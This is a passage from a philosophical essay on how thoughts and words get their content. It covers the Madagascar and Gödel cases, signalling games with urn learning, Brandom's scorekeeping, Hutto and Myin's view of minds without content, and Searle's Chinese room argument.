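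*What is in a name* (2018) reports the same difference between American and Chinese seven-year-olds, using a task in which they judged whether statements were true. If this is right, later schooling can't be the cause. However, *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation* notes that Chinese and Japanese have no articles, so their equivalent of "the person who discovered the theorem" can be ambiguous where the English isn't. In two experiments that controlled for this, Japanese speakers' answers suggested that they may not differ from English speakers. Researchers have found the difference repeatedly, but we don't yet know how much of it comes from how people understand names and how much from the wording of the questions.

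Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, sees little broader significance in the finding that intuitions about the Gödel case vary, and remarks that the case is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory. Kripke's Feynman example, for instance, doesn't depend on a story about a stolen manuscript. Mallon, Machery and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion in *Against Arguments from Reference*. They think philosophers should stop deriving conclusions about other subjects from theories of reference, because people's intuitions about reference vary both between cultures and within them. They defend this position against Michael Devitt and other critics in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What*.

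I think intuitions can show how a group of people uses names, but not that everyone must use them that way. If people in Hong Kong really used "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, the name would refer to that person when they used it. They wouldn't be mistaken, just as speakers of different languages aren't mistaken when they put their verbs in different places.

The experiments also matter less for the question of control than for Kripke's argument. If the description theory is right about John, his beliefs do more to determine whom he is talking about, but that person is Schmidt, whom he has never heard of and didn't mean to discuss.

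### How much does an intention to defer do?

Kripke thinks John's own intentions still matter even if his words get their reference from a chain of other people. He says that when you pick up a name from someone, you must intend to refer to whatever that person uses it to refer to. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, a causal chain connects your use of the name to the emperor, but you are not talking about the emperor. You lack the intention to keep the name's earlier reference, which philosophers call a deferential intention.

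Gareth Evans described a case in which a name's reference changed even though everyone seems to have had the right intention. "Madagascar" was once the name of a part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and thought the name referred to an island, and we now use it for the island. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and those who read him meant to use it as he did. If a chain of deferential intentions were enough to preserve reference, "Madagascar" would still refer to the mainland, and most of what we say about Madagascar would be false. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Evans agreed with Kripke that naming has a causal component but thought Kripke's theory needed to be amended.

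In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) tells a simplified version of what happened next. Because of Polo's book, European mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500, a storm blew the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course, and he came upon a large island roughly where the map showed one. In Michaelson's version, Dias and his crew called it Madagascar, though the real Dias called it Saint Lawrence and the name Madagascar came later. They meant to use the name as the mapmakers did and also to talk about the island in front of them, and they didn't know that these intentions conflicted.

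Kripke replies to Evans, in an addendum to his lectures, that the present intention to refer to the island overrides the older intention to preserve the reference. We use names to communicate, and by now everyone around us uses "Madagascar" for the island. In *Madagascar revisited* (2014), Burgess explains the contrast with the Gödel case by distinguishing kinds of intention. Roughly, a sailor who sees the island can intend to talk about that very island, but John, the speaker in the Gödel case, has never had anything to do with Schmidt and can intend at most to talk about whoever proved the theorem.

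This helps explain how reference could shift, but not when it did. On Devitt's theory, each use of the name by someone looking at the island pushes its reference a little further towards the island, until the new uses outweigh the old ones. Michaelson objects that this requires a complicated system for weighing uses, and that Dias's crew would have kept saying false things about the mainland long after they landed. He proposes that you can name something without intending to. Whether Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing depended on what other musicians did later. Likewise, whether Dias made a mistake or started a new practice depended on whether later speakers used the name to keep track of the island. If Michaelson is right, what you refer to now can depend on how people who haven't been born yet will use the name.

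In *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent*, Santambrogio (2014) argues that no name changed its reference and that a new name came into existence instead. Even on this account, the speakers lacked intentional control, since none of them meant to create a new name.

The Madagascar case shows that a deferential intention isn't sufficient to keep a word's reference fixed, and a case of Kripke's also suggests this. A teacher tells his class that George Smith squared the circle, which is impossible. He uses the first name that comes into his head, and it happens to be his neighbour's. The pupils presumably intend to use the name as he does, and a chain leads back to the neighbour, but Kripke doubts that they now have a false belief about the neighbour.

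It is harder to say whether the intention is necessary. A small child who asks who Feynman is has probably never thought about reference, and Burge's patient picked up "arthritis" without deciding to defer to anyone. If a deferential intention has to be an explicit plan, hardly anybody has one. On the other hand, a parrot that repeats "Napoleon" isn't referring to anyone, so copying the sound with no other plans for it can't be enough. Unlike the parrot, the child and the patient are ready to use the word with other people and to accept correction from them. Something like this readiness seems necessary for borrowing a word's meaning. We can call it an implicit intention, though it is closer to a habit than to a decision. Even on Kripke's account, you may need the intention only when you learn the name. Michaelson doubts Kripke meant that you have to renew it each time you speak.

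Whether or not the intention is implicit, it can't explain why "elm" applies to elms and "beech" to beeches, because Putnam has the same intention for both words, namely to use each as other people do. The intention connects him to other speakers, whose use of the words determines which trees they apply to. He can refuse to defer to them, as the aardvark's owner does, but while he defers he doesn't control which trees he is talking about. There must also be speakers whose words don't get their reference by deference, since otherwise we would have another version of the regress of intentions.

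If an implicit intention to defer counts as an intention, deferential content is not strictly free-floating, because that intention helps fix the content. But the individual does not choose the content, and it depends on the world, so they can do little more to control it than opt out of deferring.

### Could we change meanings on purpose?

If speakers can shift the meaning of a word by accident, perhaps they could also do it deliberately. Conceptual engineering is the project of improving our concepts instead of just analysing them. For example, someone might think our concept of marriage or race is confused or unjust, and propose a better one for the same word.

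Herman Cappelen defends the project in *Fixing Language* (2018), but he concludes that the processes that fix meaning are largely beyond our control. Meanings depend on things like past uses, expert opinion and our surroundings. We can't change the past, and we don't know in enough detail how these factors combine. Cappelen still thinks we should keep trying, much as people campaign for justice without being able to guarantee it.

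In "The externalist challenge to conceptual engineering", Steffen Koch replies that this overlooks a slower kind of control. You can't lower your resting heart rate just by deciding to, but you can by running regularly for a few months. Similarly, nobody can change a word's meaning at will, but if Evans or Devitt is right about how reference shifts, a group could deliberately shift a word's reference by consistently applying it to different things, as happened by mistake with "Madagascar".

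The division of linguistic labour can make it easier for a group to deliberately change what a word means. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and textbooks soon followed. No such authority governs most words, and Cappelen could point out that campaigns to change their meanings often fail or have effects that nobody wanted. How much control groups have is partly an empirical question, and it probably varies from word to word.

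Koch's argument gives the individual very little control, however. Each astronomer had only one vote, and other people had none. The group's intentions affect the new meaning only indirectly, by leading people to use the word differently, and this new use fixes its meaning. If the campaign had the same effect on usage for some other reason, the word would end up with the same meaning.

### Knowing what you think

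Cases of slow switching raise a further worry about content that depends on our surroundings. In one such case, someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. He wakes up in what looks like his own bedroom, drinks a glass of XYZ and notices nothing. Most philosophers who accept Putnam's view think that at first he would still have thoughts about water, so he would be wrong to think his glass held water. After many years of bathing in XYZ and talking about it with the locals, his word "water" would refer to XYZ, and his thoughts would be about XYZ too.

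Michaelson's version shows that the switch doesn't have to involve other people. A hermit called Olop lives alone on Madagascar and wakes up on a perfect copy of it on Twin Earth. He keeps calling it "Madagascar" for the rest of his life. The usual view is that the name gradually comes to refer to the copy, although nobody ever talks to him.

Oscar can't detect the change by examining his thoughts, because his old thoughts about water and his new ones about XYZ seem exactly alike to him. To find out which he is having, he would apparently need to do chemistry or learn where he has been living. But people normally know what they are thinking without research. If externalism implies that they don't, that is a serious objection to it.

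Burge's reply, in "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988), concerns judgements such as "I am thinking that water is wet". When Oscar makes this judgement, he thinks the very thought that he says he is thinking, so whatever determines the content of the thought also determines which thought the judgement is about. If he has been on Twin Earth long enough for the thought to be about XYZ, the judgement is about a thought about XYZ, and it is still true. Oscar can know what he is thinking without being able to tell the two thoughts apart, just as you can know that you are holding a loaf of bread without being able to rule out every possible imitation.

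Dennett counted Burge among those who had given up the idea that we have special authority over our thoughts. This argument keeps a limited version of that idea, on which you can't be wrong about what you are thinking while you are thinking it, even if you have no control over what the thought is about and couldn't explain what makes it about that.

The argument covers much less self-knowledge than we usually think we have. Boghossian raised a difficulty about memory. If someone tells Oscar about the switch and asks whether he was thinking about water or XYZ on a certain day years ago, he can't say. Boghossian argues that if Oscar hasn't forgotten anything, he can't have known at the time either. Sorgiovanni (2015) also argues that slow switching can undermine self-knowledge given Burge's views about content, but not on an approach that draws on the later Wittgenstein.

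One answer to Boghossian is that Oscar could lose knowledge by moving to another planet, without forgetting anything in the ordinary sense. He may no longer have a word that means water and not XYZ, so he may be unable to express what he used to know. But the move could also make his reasoning invalid. Suppose he remembers that he learned to swim in water, looks at the lake outside his window, and concludes that he learned to swim in the same liquid. If his memory is still about water and his new belief is about XYZ, his argument uses one word for two liquids and is invalid, even if he checks it carefully.

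## Conventions and norms that nobody designed

A speaker can defer to other people's use of "elm" only if somebody already uses the word, so the first people to use words had nobody to defer to. They also couldn't have met to agree on what their words would mean, since they would have needed a language to do so. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis tried to explain how conventions can exist without anyone ever having agreed on them.

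### Lewis on convention

Lewis thought that conventions solve coordination problems. In a coordination problem, people do well if their actions fit together, and there is more than one way to make them fit. Two drivers who meet on a road can both keep right or both keep left, and it hardly matters which, as long as they do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition. Slightly simplified, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if:

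1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about how their actions should combine;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all or all but one do;
5. there is an alternative regularity that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that all or all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge in the group. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. Driving on the right in the United States meets these conditions. The practice sustains itself because each driver has a reason to keep right as long as she expects the others to.

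Lewis's definition requires people who follow a convention to know that there are alternatives and to expect others to follow it too. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members don't know of any alternative, but their language seems as conventional as ours. Expectations also have content, since expecting an oncoming driver to keep right is a thought about her and the road. Lewis's conventions could therefore explain how words get their meaning from people who can already think, but not how anyone's thoughts came to be about anything.

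### A code without expectations

Lewis also described a signalling game, which Brian Skyrms later used to show how signals could acquire meaning without any expectations. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and then acts. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that we can define perfect communication between the players without assuming that they have a mental language.

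In the simplest version, the world is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2. The sender can choose signal A or B, and the receiver can do act 1 or 2. Each player earns 1 point when the number of the act matches the number of the state, and nothing otherwise. Two codes would give them a perfect record. They could use A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the other way round. Nothing about the signals favours either code.

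The players can be as simple as urns of balls. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with a ball marked 1 and a ball marked 2. In every round, the sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver draws a ball at random from the urn for that signal and does the act marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the act matched the state, each adds another ball with the same mark to the urn they drew from. If it didn't, they change nothing.

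Here is how the first four rounds might go. The last four columns show the contents of the urns after each round.

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Match? | Sender, state 1 | Sender, state 2 | Receiver, signal A | Receiver, signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | one 1, one 2 | one 1, one 2 |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Yes | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | one 1, one 2 |
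| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | No | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | one 1, one 2 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Yes | 1 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | two 1s, one 2 |
| 4 | 2 | A | 2 | Yes | 1 A, 2 B | 3 A, 1 B | one 1, three 2s | two 1s, one 2 |

The first match was luck, but it made the receiver twice as likely to answer A with act 2 as with act 1, which led to a failure in round 2. After round 4, the players have a 59% chance of success in the next round, up from 50% at the start, and they are drifting towards the code that pairs A with state 2. If the first few draws had gone differently, they could have drifted towards the other code.

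Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that this process works in the long run. With probability 1, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1, and each of the two codes has a probability of 1/2 of being the one that emerges. To see why the players don't stay at the level of guesswork, consider the quantity

Q = (A balls for state 1 × B balls for state 2) − (B balls for state 1 × A balls for state 2),

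which we calculate from the sender's urns. At the start Q is 0, because the sender is equally likely to send A in either state. After round 4 it is 1 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −5. Argiento and colleagues worked with shares of the balls instead of numbers, and showed that once Q differs from 0, it tends on average to move further away from 0 in the same direction until the players approach a perfect code. Guesswork is an equilibrium only in the way that a pencil can balance on its point.

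No player in this signaling game intends to communicate. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) remark in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players may not even know they are in a communication game.

### What the signals mean

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities. For signal A, the amount of information about the state is

P(1 given A) × log₂[P(1 given A) / P(1)] + P(2 given A) × log₂[P(2 given A) / P(2)].

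At the start, A leaves the probability of each state at 1/2, so it carries no information. After round 4, it raises the probability of state 2 to 9/13, or about 0.69, and carries about 0.11 bits. In a perfect code, it raises that probability from 1/2 to 1 and carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The players created this information themselves, whereas people who learned that smoke means fire discovered a connection that already existed.

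Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, from non-natural meaning, as when a conductor's bell means the bus is full. Skyrms replies that all meaning is natural, because conventions are created by evolution and learning, which are natural processes. But the bell can be rung when the bus isn't full, and a measure of information doesn't explain what makes that signal false. Suppose the players have nearly perfected their code when the sender draws one of the few A balls from the urn for state 1. The receiver does act 2 and both lose. To say that the signal was false, we need a reason to think that A was *supposed* to go with state 2. Etiological function provides one, since the players use A because of past successes, nearly all of which were in state 2. Mann and Pain (2021) note in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that Skyrms's senders and receivers have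 the same structure as Millikan's producers and consumers.

Even so, it isn't clear whether A means "The state is 2" or "Do act 2". In a perfect code, A carries one bit of information about the state and one bit about the act, and nothing in the game makes it a report rather than an order.

The economist Robert Sugden has a more general objection to models like this one. When we label the urns, we have already decided which occasions count as the same state and which sounds count as the same signal. Players who grouped occasions differently, the way quus groups sums, would learn different things from the same history. Sugden concludes that players must share standards about which patterns to continue before they can learn a code. He seems to be right, but the standards needn't come from anyone's intentions. Animals of the same species could share them because they inherited similar senses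 and brains.

### How agents can get stuck

In 1996 Skyrms called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". He withdrew this claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, partly because meaning may not emerge when one state is much more common than the other.

Suppose that state 1 occurs 90% of the time. Instead of two players with urns, there is now a population of senders and a population of receivers, and more successful types become more common. Every receiver ignores the signals and always does act 1, which earns an average of 0.9. Half the senders always send A and the other half always send B. A full code would earn 1, but consider what happens to newcomers:

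- A new sender who sends different signals in different states still earns 0.9, because the receivers aren't paying attention.
- A new receiver who does act 1 after A and act 2 after B gets each signal half the time, whatever the state. She earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The new receivers do much worse than the old ones and disappear. If the states were equally likely, ignoring the signals would earn only 0.5, so a receiver would lose nothing by starting to respond to them.

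Random mutation can help signalling evolve when one state is more common than the other. Skyrms reports a calculation by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger showing that, if senders and receivers mutate at the same small rate, signalling always evolves unless the probability of the more common state is above a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, there is no such threshold. Higher stakes can also compensate for a state's rarity. Beavers rarely meet predators, but a beaver that ignored every warning slap might soon be killed.

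With three states, agents can get stuck with an imperfect code even if all the states are equally likely. They may use one signal for two states and the other two as synonyms for the third, and so succeed 2/3 of the time. In simulations of evolving populations, this happened in 4.7% of trials. Hu and colleagues prove that urn learning can also end up with such a code, and remark that most common languages have flaws of this kind.

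### People who made a language

Experiments suggest that people can arrive at codes in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Bruner and colleagues (2018) found that a simple evolutionary model predicted people's behaviour well in several small signalling games. Other experiments suggest that more sophisticated reasoning plays a role, for example when people develop conventions with a particular partner. But the people in these experiments already had a language, and they were playing games that someone else had designed.

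Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other and no common sign language. Then new schools in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers focused on teaching Spanish, without much success, but the children developed signs among themselves, and new pupils learned these from older ones.

Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied the result in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004). They compared three groups of ten signers, who had joined the community before 1984, between 1984 and 1993, or later. They also filmed the gestures of ten hearing Spanish speakers. Everyone watched a cartoon in which a cat swallows a bowling ball and wobbles down a steep street, and then told the story to someone else. The hearing people showed the wobbling and the descent in a single gesture, and the first group of signers usually did the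 same. Signers in the two later groups more often made separate signs, one after the other, for the manner of movement and its direction. People can combine such separate signs with others to describe new events.

The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it shows how the language changed only if older signers still sign roughly as they did when they were young. It also differs from the urn game because the children meant to communicate. But they could intend to tell a friend about a cat without intending to give their language separate signs for manner and direction. The younger signers can't simply have copied this way of signing from the older ones, who seldom used it.

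Ruth Millikan's account of convention suits these children better than Lewis's. As *Convention for One* (2026) summarises it, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent and not because it works better than the alternatives. If your children say "gesundheit" after a sneeze because you do, that is a convention, but if they copy your habit of slicing bread with a knife instead of a fork, that is not, because knives cut bread better. A child can copy a sign in this way without any expectations about what the whole group will do. Both kinds of explanation can also apply to the same case. The urn players have a code because having one benefits them, but they have *this* code because of their early successes with it.

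*Convention for One* argues that a convention doesn't need a group. Kate often wakes at night and can't remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping over the bottle once she has taken it. The earlier Kate is the sender and the later Kate is the receiver, and the opposite code would have worked equally well. But Kate intends the tipped bottle to remind her, so its intentionality is derived, like a map's. Content can therefore be conventional without being free-floating. The urn players' code differs from Kate's because no intention played a part in its history.

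### Brandom: keeping score

A signal in these games goes with one state and one act, but claims are also connected to each other. If a ball is red, it is coloured and isn't green all over. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom tries to explain content by these connections and how people hold each other to them.

On Brandom's account, someone who claims that a ball is red undertakes a commitment, much as she would by making a promise. The claim also commits her to the ball's being coloured, and others may ask for her reasons. If the reasons are good, she is entitled to her claim. While she stands by it, she can't also be entitled to say that the ball is green all over. The people she talks to keep track of her commitments and entitlements, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game. A claim's meaning depends on what it commits people to and what would entitle them to it.

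He also distinguishes a report from a mere reaction this way. Iron reliably rusts in damp air, but it isn't reporting the damp. In *Two Connected Philosophical Puzzles*, a Syndicate symposium on a book by the philosopher Carl Sachs, Ramirez explains that an observer responds to her surroundings by undertaking a commitment. Others treat her as entitled to it only if, for example, she was looking in the right direction, had her eyes open and wasn't drunk.

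On Brandom's account, people have little control over what they have said. When Burge's patient says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he commits himself to the claim that he has an inflamed joint there, whether or not he realises it. His intentions explain why he said it, but not what follows from it.

Creatures that don't make claims are a problem for Brandom's account. Ramirez points out that making a report depends on many bodily skills of perception and action. But this shows only that Brandom's speakers need such skills. It leaves open whether an animal with the same skills and no language has thoughts about anything. In his response to Ramirez, Sachs cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that great apes can solve problems by imagining the results of different actions. If only players of Brandom's game have real content, then an ape that imagines reaching some fruit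 isn't really thinking about fruit. Sachs adds that such a view would also have serious implications for how we regard people with cognitive impairments.

### Hutto and Myin: minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, by contrast, think that a frog's state can be directed at a fly without representing the fly as being any particular way, so it has no content in the strict sense. They call this directedness Ur-intentionality. The frog's state has an evolved function and can fail to perform it, but that failure doesn't make the state false. On their view, content arises only with social practices, particularly making claims.

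They call the problem of explaining content in terms of natural processes the Hard Problem of Content, and believe teleosemantics can't solve it. One reason is that correlation isn't content. The number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age, but the rings aren't a claim about it, and giving a state the function of correlating with something doesn't seem to turn it into a claim either.

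Mann and Pain accept that correlation plus function may not be enough, but reply that Millikan doesn't rely on correlation. Smoke can mislead people, but it can't be false, because nothing produces it to guide anyone's behaviour. The frog's visual system, by contrast, produces its signal for the tongue mechanism to use. The signal is true when the conditions the tongue mechanism needs are present, and false when the frog snaps at a shadow. It can also be true by accident, if the visual system misfires just when a fly is there.

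Hutto and Myin agree that the frog has such a mechanism and that evolution gave it a function. The dispute could therefore be only about whether to use the word "false" for a mismatch. Mann and Pain raise this worry, but think that Hutto and Myin avoid it by also requiring that a state with content present its object in a particular way.

Suppose Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and he is upset. Fred doesn't know that Twain was Clemens. His two beliefs are true under the same conditions, so it seems that something else about their content must explain why only one of them upsets him. Hutto and Myin argue that natural selection can't supply this extra element. Mann and Pain, following Millikan, answer that the content doesn't need an extra element, because Fred has two separate mental structures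 for keeping track of the same man, and only one of them is connected with his memories of his neighbour. This explains his reaction without giving the two beliefs different contents.

Their answer is plausible, although many philosophers would still say Fred learned something new from the grocer. Either way, it is hard to see why we should use a puzzle about someone with two names to decide whether a frog can be wrong about a shadow.

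John Haugeland argued that biology can't account for a mistake that a whole species makes. In his example, birds live among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, so the birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies. A certain pattern of red and green stripes sets off the same reaction, although striped butterflies are usually safe to eat. Haugeland denies that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because nothing determines that they are detecting yellow rather than yellow-or-striped. Millikan could agree about yellow. But if avoiding butterflies helped the birds' ancestors only when the butterflies were poisonous, then on her theory the state that triggers avoidance means that a butterfly is poisonous, and the whole species is wrong about the edible striped ones.

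### Does the practice presuppose thought?

If content depends on social practice, the people who started the practice can't have had any content to begin with. This leads to an objection to both Brandom and Hutto and Myin:

1. Content exists only where people treat each other as committed to claims.
2. To treat someone as committed to a claim, you have to think that she is committed to it.
3. That thought has content.
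4. So content must exist before the practice that is supposed to produce it.

This is the regress of intentions again, with the scorekeepers' thoughts in place of the speaker's intentions.

Brandom can deny the second step, because treating someone as committed can consist in how you act toward them. In one of his examples, a community beats anyone who tries to enter a hut without showing a leaf from the right kind of tree. Its members can treat the leaf as a permit without having any thoughts about permits.

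But the community could beat the wrong person. If the right people to beat are simply the ones its members are disposed to beat, the community as a whole can never be wrong, which is the old problem with dispositions on a larger scale. We could instead say that the right people are those they *ought* to beat, but that assumes a norm. Brandom accepts this second option, since he doesn't try to derive norms from non-normative facts. This avoids the circle, because a norm isn't a thought, but it doesn't explain where the norms come from.

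Hutto and Myin want an explanation that fits with natural science, so this reply is less useful to them. They can say that children learn to make claims through praise and correction, which work on a child who has no contentful thoughts yet. Signalling games support this up to a point, since they show that coordination can begin without thought. But if a history of success can't make the frog's signal true or false, why should a history of praise make a child's first words true or false? They could reply that people, unlike frogs, reject claims *as false*. But rejecting a claim as false, rather than just shouting at whoever made the noise, seems to require understanding what the claim says. That understanding is already contentful thought, so circularity looks hard to avoid.

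Mann and Pain suggest that commitment might depend on functions, including those that come from trial and error or cultural evolution. This would remove the circularity, but it would create a problem for Hutto and Myin. Social practice would then be only one of several histories that can give a state its content, and there would be no reason to deny content to the frog. Nobody has yet shown in detail how functions could amount to being committed to a claim.

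Group activity among animals might also show that thought comes before social practice. In *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, Kaufmann (2026) argues that when chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast hunt together, their joint intention consists of individual plans that fit together. One chimpanzee might anticipate driving the prey towards another, and Kaufmann thinks it can anticipate this without language or concepts. If so, a joint practice can depend on individual states that already have content. Kaufmann admits that it is very controversial whether the chimpanzees really collaborate or just pursue the same goal at the same time. Since even urns can coordinate, coordinated behaviour alone can't settle this.

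The circularity objection is strong against the claim that *all* content comes from social practice, but it has no force against the more modest claim that practices give new contents to creatures that can already perceive and want things. Brandom's account is most attractive for concepts like justice, which are hard to explain with teleosemantics. People who call a law unjust take on commitments, such as objecting to similar laws proposed elsewhere.

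## What the individual contributes: consciousness and rational control

The theories discussed so far explain what thoughts are about mainly by appeal to evolution, learning and other people. Some philosophers think these explanations leave out the thinker. Some hold that a state can't be about anything unless it is conscious or connected to consciousness. Others hold that real thought requires someone who can make up her own mind and answer for her conclusions. These requirements are separate, since a newborn baby presumably feels hunger but has no opinions to revise, and we can at least imagine a creature that weighs evidence but feels nothing.

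### Searle's Chinese room

If you are thirsty, you want to drink, however anyone else interprets your behaviour. Searle says that a state like this has *intrinsic* intentionality, his term for the original intentionality that Dennett denies anyone has. A gardener who calls her lawn thirsty is using a metaphor, since the lawn doesn't want anything. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thinks it is also a metaphor to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. We find it natural to talk about tools this way because they serve our purposes.

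Searle holds that certain brain processes cause intrinsic intentionality. The Chinese room is his argument that running a computer program could never be enough to produce it.

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the computer literally understood the story.

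Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He also has a program, a set of rules in English for choosing which shapes to hand back in response to others. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, or that they call the shapes he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Since he does everything the program requires, running it can't be sufficient for understanding Chinese.

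According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But that doesn't by itself show that the system doesn't understand it, because a part of you can have a property that you lack. Your heart, for example, weighs about 300 grams. Searle has a better point when he says that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers. He and his opponents disagree about whether right answers are enough, so neither side can simply assume its own view.

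The robot reply, which is closer to the theories of content in earlier sections, is that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle remarks that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that a program alone isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from a camera and others move the legs. He knows nothing about the camera or the legs, so he understands no more than before.

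A teleosemanticist wouldn't expect the man inside Searle's robot to understand what its symbols mean. On Millikan's theory, the frog's signal is about food because of what such signals did for the frog's ancestors, and no part of the frog needs to know this. Likewise, the man could be as ignorant as a nerve cell, and we could conclude nothing about the robot from that. The Chinese room is a good argument against the claim that a program fixes content by itself, but it does little to refute theories that appeal to causes and history.

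Other critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve impulse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagines a man who runs the same simulation by turning valves in a set of water pipes, and finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the impulses but not the brain's power to cause intentional states. He allows that Martians might have this power even if their brains are made of different stuff, just as a chemical other than chlorophyll might turn out to support photosynthesis. But he doesn't say what the power consists in, or how it makes one brain state about hamburgers and another about restaurants. So when he calls a state's content "intrinsic", he means that it doesn't depend on an interpreter, but he leaves open what fixes it.

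### Must a thought be able to become conscious?

Consciousness plays only a small part in the 1980 paper. In later work it became central, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a restatement from 2010 on which running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". Searle connects the two by way of what he calls aspectual shape. We always think of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane can admire Superman without admiring Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out a simplified version of his argument:

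1. All intentional states have an aspectual shape.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. So every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle's connection principle says that an unconscious state can be mental only if it could become conscious. By this principle, you can still believe that Paris is in France while you are asleep, because your brain is in a state that can make you consciously think so. But linguists say that we unconsciously follow rules of grammar that we could never become aware of. If Searle is right, our brains don't represent these rules, and our nerve cells only behave as if they did.

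The second step is the weak one. Mann and Pain answered the puzzle about Mark Twain by proposing that Fred has two mental structures for keeping track of one man. This would explain why Fred thinks of him in two ways, without requiring either structure to be conscious. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) answers Searle similarly, using Millikan's functions to define intentionality without mentioning consciousness.

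Searle's position also has an internal tension. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that if a state needs consciousness to have its aspectual shape, it isn't clear how the mere possibility of becoming conscious could provide it. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, argues that Searle's reasoning is also incompatible with unconscious mental causes. Suppose Lois avoids Clark because of a resentment she isn't aware of. Her behaviour makes sense only if she resents him as Clark and not as Superman, so the resentment seems to need its aspectual shape while it is still unconscious.

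Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that it is hard to say what "could become conscious" means. If it is enough that someone might invent a pill that lets us observe our own grammatical processing, then the rules of grammar could become conscious, and the principle no longer excludes them. Searle could insist that the same state must be able to become conscious. But remembering a word that was on the tip of your tongue changes what you can do so much that the conscious state may be a different one. Similarly, Paul Revere's shout that the British were coming perhaps could not have been a whisper, although a whisper could have had the same content.

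Fodor and Lepore admit that this is a technical objection and that a better formulation might avoid it. Their more serious complaint is that Searle never explains why consciousness should matter to content. He argues that nothing else could distinguish real intentionality from fake intentionality, but this argument is only as convincing as his case against the alternatives.

### A duplicate with your experiences

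Defenders of phenomenal intentionality try to explain the connection by starting from experience. As Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, describes it, the main approach since the late 1970s has been to look for a natural relation between states of the brain and conditions outside it. Phenomenal intentionality wouldn't depend on any such relation. Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask you to imagine a creature whose experience has been exactly like yours throughout its existence. It might be a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying the signals that your brain gets from your senses. Slightly simplified, they argue as follows:

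1. When you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, your duplicate has the same experience. For either experience to be accurate, there must be a picture there and it must be crooked. So the experiences share some content.
2. Your duplicate accepts what it seems to see in the same way as you do, so it has the same beliefs about what is in front of it.
3. It is also like something to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner, and your duplicate has that experience too. So you share many thoughts that go beyond what you perceive.
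4. What your experience is like depends only on your brain. The outside world affects it only by causing signals that reach the brain.
5. So there is a great deal of content that doesn't depend on anything outside you.

If this is right, Swampman has thoughts from his first moment, provided that he is conscious.

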